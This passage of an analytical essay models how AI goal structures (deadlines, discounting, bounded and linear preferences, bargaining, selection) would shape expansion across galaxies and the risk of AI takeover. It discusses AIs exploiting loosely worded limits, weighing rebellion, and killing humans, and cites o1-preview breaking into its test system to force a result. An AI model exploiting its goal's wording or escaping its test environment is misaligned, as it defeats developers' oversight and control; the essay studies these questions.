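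These are upper limits, because an investment also has to return more than it uses before the deadline. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes 31 years to turn Mercury into mirrors around the Sun. An AI with a ten-year task would have no reason to start unless the first mirrors helped within that time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out this time pressure, because its agent chooses when to stop and values only the final state.

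A deadline on an AI's activity works differently from a deadline on what it values. Suppose developers will switch an AI off in a year, and it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at any time in the future. It has a year to launch one self-copying machine, which can then build everything else without it. The deadline might even make it hurry, since it will have no later chance. If it instead cares only about paperclips that exist before the switch-off date, launching the machine would gain it nothing.

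A goal could also cover a period that moves along with the present, such as "the next ten years". An AI with this goal wouldn't send a probe to Andromeda, because the probe wouldn't arrive within the period. It might still settle a star five light years away if the colony could make enough paperclips in the remaining years to justify the launch. The colony would then apply the goal to its own next ten years, and could settle another star for the same reason. The AI could spread through the Milky Way this way without ever having a reason to cross to another galaxy.

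### Steady discounting

Instead of having a deadline, an AI might discount the future. *Utility Functions* covers AIs with extremely high or low discount rates. If an AI discounts at a rate d per year and its probes travel at close to light speed, they reach something r light years away in about r years, and it keeps a share e^(−dr) of its value.

More distant regions are worth less, but there are more of them. A thin shell of space at distance r has a volume proportional to r^2, so if stars are spread evenly, the value at that distance is proportional to r^2 × e^(−dr). This peaks at r = 2/d and then falls towards zero. The average distance, weighted by value, is the integral of r^3 × e^(−dr) divided by the integral of r^2 × e^(−dr), which is (6/d^4) / (2/d^3) = 3/d. For an agent that expands at the speed of light and discounts at 1% a year, the average is 300 light years, well inside the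 Milky Way. At half that speed, it is 150 light years.

The next table applies the formula to lower rates. Stars are grouped into galaxies separated by huge gaps, so the average distances are only a rough guide. For the last column, Ord's figures imply that half of the reachable galaxies are more than about 30 billion years' travel away at light speed.

| Discount rate per year | Average distance of value (3/d) | Share of value left at Andromeda | Share left after 30 billion years |
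|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 light years | about 10^-11,000 | none to speak of |
| 0.01% | 30,000 light years | about 10^-109 | none to speak of |
| 1 in a million | 3 million light years | 8% | none to speak of |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million light years | 78% | none to speak of |
| 1 in 100 billion | limited by what the AI can reach | almost 100% | 74% |

An AI can still have a reason to send a probe to a galaxy after discounting has removed nearly all of the galaxy's value, because even the heavy copying machine needs only about eight minutes of one star's output. Discounted to the time of arrival, a galaxy of 100 billion stars supplies 100 billion × 1/d years of one star's output, where d is the annual discount rate. A journey of r years multiplies that by e^(−dr). For Andromeda, the result equals eight minutes of output at a discount rate of about 0.002% a year, and for a galaxy 30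 billion years away at about two in a billion a year. At rates between roughly 0.0001% and 0.002% a year, the AI would take Andromeda if it were safe but would accept hardly any risk for it.

An AI with a 1% discount rate wouldn't necessarily stop at the average distance of 300 light years. Bostrom argues that such an AI never finds a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile, and his argument applies to each step of a journey. Once a colony exists 300 light years away, the next star is only a few light years from it, and the AI discounts the resources it uses for that launch and the launch's benefits by the same factor.

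The AI stops expanding when the next gap is too wide to cross in one step. With a 1% discount rate, a star's future output is worth 100 years of output at the time of arrival, and eight minutes of output is enough for a launch. The AI would therefore cross gaps of up to about 1,600 light years, which is far more than it needs to settle the whole Milky Way. Andromeda is about 1,600 times further away than this limit. Ord mentions that slow travellers could use stars that float between galaxies as waypoints, but keeping the gaps below 1,600 light years would take about a billion of them in a sphere with a radius of a million light years.

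This result depends on the discounting being exponential, so that each year of delay reduces value by the same percentage. Suppose an AI instead divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + 0.01t. It gives a reward next year about 1% less weight than one today, just like the AI with a 1% rate. But a galaxy reached after 30 billion years keeps about three billionths of its value, so 20 billion such galaxies are worth roughly as much as 60 galaxies today. Distant galaxies would dominate this AI's plans, although nobody could tell the two AIs apart by offering them choices between rewards today and rewards next year.

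A mixture of goals causes a similar problem. If 99.9% of an AI's utility is discounted at 1% a year and 0.1% comes from an undiscounted linear goal measured in the same units, the undiscounted goal would soon determine almost all of the AI's choices, because it covers 20 billion galaxies for billions of years.

### How a loosely worded limit fails

Designers might try to confine an AI to Earth by adding "on Earth" to its goal, but the AI's behavior would depend on how they define Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the real world has no intrinsic boundaries between regions, so a designer has to draw them. If "Earth" means any planet with Earth's size, composition and history, the AI could build more of them. One copy for every reachable star would make 2 × 10^21 Earths. Each could hold another 10^25 paperclips, so the goal would again be linear.

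The AI might act on this reading without being confident of it. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that copies of Earth count, and measures utility in paperclips under both readings. The copies would then have an expected value of 2 × 10^12 Earths, against one Earth for the ordinary reading. If it instead rated each outcome as a share of the best possible under each reading, the copies would get only a billionth of the weight, and it would have little reason to gamble for them. A designer who leaves the AI unsure what "Earth" means would therefore also have to decide how it should compare the readings.

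Defining "Earth" as the planet itself raises other difficulties. If it means the atoms that make up the planet now, the AI could carry them anywhere, and if it means the planet's orbit around the Sun, the AI could fill that orbit with new planets.

A time limit has to specify whose clock it uses. Suppose the AI discounts future value by 1% for each year that it experiences. Heyl's travellers could visit galaxies almost as far away as a round trip allows and return within about a century of their own time, so discounting would reduce the value of the trip by only about two thirds. Reaching such speeds would take an enormous amount of energy, but an AI could travel more slowly. It could switch itself off before launch, coast to Andromeda at half the speed of light, and switch back on five million years later without having experienced any delay.

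## Agents with several goals, and many agents with different goals

An AI might have several goals at once, such as winning a raffle, keeping a promise and having more paperclips in the world. If its utility is the sum of these parts, a weak desire for ever more paperclips would give every galaxy some value. This doesn't determine how much the AI would risk for those galaxies.

### A small linear goal beside a large bounded one

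Take the raffle AI with K at one star system (10^-11 galaxies) and add a weak wish for as many paperclips as possible. If the same resources can serve both goals, its utility is

R/(R + K) + eR

where R is the number of galaxies it holds and e is the weight of the wish, here 10^-20 per galaxy. The raffle can add at most 1 to this AI's utility, and paperclips from all 20 billion galaxies would add only 2 × 10^-10.

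The marginal value of a galaxy is K/(R + K)^2 + e. The first term, which comes from the raffle, shrinks roughly with the square of R and drops below e at about √(K/e), or roughly 30,000 galaxies. Beyond that point the AI wants more galaxies mainly for paperclips, and the next one always adds at least 10^-20. An AI with ten billion galaxies would gain about 10^11 times as much from the next one as an AI with the same number that cared only about the raffle.

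In the standard test case, success adds 10^-11 from the raffle and 2 × 10^-10 from paperclips, while failure loses 0.5. The break-even risk is therefore about 4 × 10^-10. This AI would take every galaxy it could get without risk, but it would not accept a one-in-a-billion chance of being reduced to one star system to get them. It would still give up an even chance of winning everything in exchange for three star systems, just as it would without the wish for paperclips.

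An AI that is easier to satisfy can be more willing to gamble, because its caution depends on failure hurting its chances in the raffle. If K were a billionth of a star system, a single star system would bring the AI within a billionth of certain victory. Failure would lower its chance of winning by only 10^-9, and the break-even risk would rise to about 17%. If the raffle were safe whatever happened, only the paperclips would matter, and the AI would gamble like a linear one.

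Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that, to encourage cooperation, developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. If the AI also has goals that call for ever more galaxies, this deters rebellion only if the AI would lose the benefit if it rebelled and failed.

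The same AI could become reckless if its raffle part counted what others have made. If others had made 100 galaxies' worth, failure would lose about 10^-15, and the AI would try for everything even with a one in 200,000 chance of success.

### Whether one open-ended preference is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns against building superintelligent AI. A page of its online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, argues that an AI with even one preference that isn't perfectly satisfied will prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources. It makes the same claim about an AI whose goals call for endless checking or defence.

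Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by MIRI, applies the argument to Earth. It compares an AI leaving Earth its tiny share of the Sun's light to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving a stranger $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky expects training to produce messy utility functions with "a hundred pieces", at least one of which would probably always gain a little from more energy.

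If 100 pieces each had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was. At 1% each, the chance would be 63%. The pieces might not be independent, since one feature of training could limit them all.

The arithmetic of the mixed AI supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a satisfied part can't cancel an unsatisfied one. But it shows only that the next galaxy has some value, which could be tiny. A reluctance to expand with a weight of 10^-9 would outweigh the paperclips from all 20 billion galaxies. Some of the hundred pieces might also be open-ended goals that count against expansion. If the AI disliked disturbing galaxies, and lost 2 × 10^-20 of value for each one it took, it would stop at about 30,000 galaxies, where the raffle's marginal value no longer made up the difference.

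In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from the sum a simplification of a reason that is harder to explain. They think a planner that keeps pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes it a little and then stops.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he disputes that the AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them just for their atoms. Humans, the one example we have, spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. He also argues that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning for the opposite purpose in his argument about the hundred pieces.

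An AI might spare humans even if only a trillionth of its concern were for them. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, mostly because keeping Earth livable would delay it by something like a month. On Ord's figures, the expansion of the universe puts about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable galaxies out of reach in a month, which falls within that range. The sunlight Earth receives matters far less, since it is only about 2 × 10^-31 of the light of all the reachable stars.

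Soares agrees that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would do so in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, points out that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who love nature might still edit out parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit the humans too. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. The page distinguishes an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them.

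Independence matters to both arguments, but almost any open-ended preference gives an AI a use for more matter, while Soares thinks only a few ways of caring about people would leave them well off. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calls near-certain extinction after a takeover implausible, given the counterarguments, but agrees that fully indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone.

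None of this gives an AI a reason to leave the other galaxies alone. If sparing Earth delayed it by a month, it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy and could still take all the rest.

### Goals added, ranked or bargained between

Christiano measures an AI's kindness by the share of its resources that it would spend on helping weak agents. An AI that adds up its goals may spend nothing on some of them. Suppose it values both paperclips and happy people linearly, but gives people a millionth of the weight. Each kilogram is then worth a million times more to it as paperclips, so it spends nothing on people. This can change if helping people has diminishing returns. If both goals are logarithmic, for example, the AI divides its resources in proportion to the weights, and a weight of one trillionth gives people 0.02 galaxies, or two billion stars. If the AI only wants the people already alive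 to keep their planet, and places a fixed value on this, that value need only exceed the value of the quarter of a galaxy it would lose through a month's delay.

An AI might instead rank its goals, so that a lower goal matters only when its options do equally well on the higher ones. If it ranked paperclips first, it would spare people only if doing so didn't mean even one fewer paperclip. If it ranked the raffle first, it would refuse any expedition that lowered its chance of winning at all, however many paperclips the expedition would yield.

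Christiano also suggests thinking of an agent as an economy of smaller agents, some of them kind. These smaller agents might resolve disagreements by Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Two linear goals with equal power would then get half the galaxies each, whereas maximizing the sum of the two goals would give every galaxy to the more productive one. With unequal power, each goal would get a share proportional to its power.

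| How the goals combine | Does the AI take the galaxies? | Does it spare Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Yes, if the next one adds more to some goals than it takes from others | If its concern for people outweighs the paperclips lost through delay |
| Ranked, paperclips first | Yes | Only if sparing it loses no paperclips at all |
| Ranked, people first | Only if this puts people at no extra risk | Yes |
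| Bargained between | Yes, for whichever goals can still use them | Yes, if the part that cares about people has some power |

### Groups with one insatiable member

A group's demand for galaxies is also unlimited if one member's goal is linear. Suppose 999 AIs want one star system each and another wants as many paperclips as possible. Once the 999 have their systems, the last one can still use everything else. A majority could forbid it to expand, but they would have to stop every launch, because a single 15-tonne probe would be enough to start settling another galaxy.

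Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the universe's resources, most will go to satisfying the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. People might turn to these preferences as they grow richer and satisfy their other wants. The essay warns that such preferences needn't be altruistic. Someone might want twice as many copies of themselves, or collect galaxies like ornaments. Forethought estimates that today's billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could earn, which is weak evidence that extra wealth doesn't by itself make people generous.

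Agents can also trade when some want far more galaxies than others. In Forethought's example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wants.

The gains can be large even when the satiable party gives up almost all it has. Suppose a raffle AI and a linear AI own ten billion galaxies each. If the raffle AI hands over all but one, it loses about 10^-11 of utility, and the linear AI nearly doubles its holdings. If the linear AI helps guard the remaining galaxy in return, and this lowers the raffle AI's chance of losing everything by 10^-10, the raffle AI gains ten times what it gave up. The raffle AI could also trade any risky prospects to the linear AI, which values them far more.

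Two linear AIs have much less to offer each other. If one wants paperclips and the other staples, every galaxy that goes to one is lost to the other. Forethought describes an exception, a hybrid good that serves both goals at once. An AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted blue objects could agree to make blue paperclips. Forethought notes that similar goals can make a hybrid harder to find, as with two people who both value worship but worship different gods.

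The deals a mixed AI would accept depend on when they are offered. With one star system, the mixed AI described earlier would refuse an even chance of gaining 60% or losing 50% of its resources, but with 100,000 galaxies it would accept, because paperclips would then matter more to it than the raffle. Forethought similarly argues that once people are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and so harder to satisfy in a bargain.

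Trade also requires that neither party would do better by taking what the other has. Yudkowsky notes that the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, assumes that both go on existing. The law didn't keep horses from being slaughtered once cars arrived. A satiable party that couldn't defend its galaxy might lose it. But if that party could fight back, a linear AI that held all the other galaxies wouldn't start a war that had even a one-in-ten-billion chance of destroying everything it had.

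Strong parties might also use threats. An AI that wanted more galaxies could threaten to make red paperclips unless a neighbour who hated them gave up some of its galaxies. Forethought worries that, on views that weigh bad things heavily, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could remove most of the value of the future. An agreement to keep to separate galaxies wouldn't prevent this unless it also covered what each side made there.

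### When a growing total makes rivalry pointless

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of vastly more resources can weaken the motive for fighting over shares. If two parties with equal holdings and logarithmic utility saw the total grow 1,000-fold, an equal split would bring each of them 6.9 units of utility, while taking 90% would bring 7.5. Taking 90% would add the same 0.6 units without any growth, but with growth a party has much more to lose by fighting. If failure left it with only its original holdings, it would fight only if the chance of failure were no more than about 8%.

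The table applies this to two AIs that could split 20 billion galaxies equally. It gives the highest chance of failure at which each kind of AI would fight for 90% of them instead.

| Goal | If failure leaves one galaxy | If failure leaves one star system |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Raffle | 4 × 10^-11 | 9 × 10^-22 |
| Raffle with a weak wish for paperclips | 42% | 2 × 10^-10 |

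Drexler's argument works well for logarithmic and bounded goals but fails for linear ones, because agents with linear goals would fight as readily over billions of galaxies as over two. The mixed AI behaves like the plain raffle AI when it could lose the raffle and almost like the linear AI when it couldn't. Drexler names exceptions, including the wish for power over others. He thinks defences could keep such actors safe from one another even if their resources were very unequal, but he doesn't go into the details.

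### Selection for expansion

Even if an AI didn't want many galaxies, its descendants might. Suppose an AI founds 1,000 colonies that each want only one galaxy, but a copying error makes one of them send probes to settle two more, and each of its descendants does the same. After ten rounds this line holds 2,047 galaxies, about twice as many as all the other colonies combined, and after 33 rounds it holds about 17 billion. *The Great Filter*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, makes the general point that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

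Vallstrom objects that colonization can't be exponential, because each entity takes up space. Once a lineage has filled the galaxies around it, it can expand only at its frontier, so the volume it holds can grow at most with the cube of time. This slows the takeover but makes travel speed matter more. If two lineages left the same galaxy together, one at 80% of light speed and the other at 50%, the faster would arrive first almost everywhere.

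*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch seeds towards other stars. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, some colonies could launch a little earlier and still keep up their numbers, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This stops only when an average of one seed per colony survives. Colonists at the frontier must then move at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. Toughness matters so much in this model that a million seeds are as good as a trillion that are half as penetrating.

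The argument needs several conditions, most of which Hanson states:

- Colonies differ in how they expand, either from the start or through later changes, and pass these differences on.
- Each colony chooses for itself, with no central control that could stop a launch.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first.
- The process lasts for enough generations for the differences to matter.

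The colonists who move fastest don't necessarily hold the most territory. In Hanson's model, few colonists stay in the places they pass through, so large regions behind the frontier can have unused resources. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to model it. Another participant expected mutations to produce squatters who settled behind the pioneers. Hanson found this plausible, though he wasn't sure how much such entities would mutate.

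An AI can keep that number low by copying itself exactly and checking the copies. If each of 20 billion colonies had a 10^-15 chance of an undetected error, the chance of any going wrong would be about one in 50,000. If the chance for each colony were 10^-9, about 20 would go wrong, but they would find no empty galaxies to take if the founder had already settled every galaxy itself. A satiable founder that sent out a few colonies and left the rest of the universe empty would leave far more room for a line of expanders. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

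Long hops between galaxies also weaken the argument. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, observes that Hanson assumes short distances and many generations, while sending probes across very long distances involves few generations. Competition inside such a civilisation might lead to different strategies. Launches also take so little energy that a colony could expand as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes allow and still use nearly all its resources for its original goal.

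Selection may also start before any AI leaves Earth. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer would call it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1-preview model found that its target program hadn't started. The model got into the system that ran the test, started the program and made it print the answer. One line of text fully achieved its goal. Developers who reward AIs for finishing hard tasks may get systems that rarely give up, but such a system could still have no use for a second galaxy.
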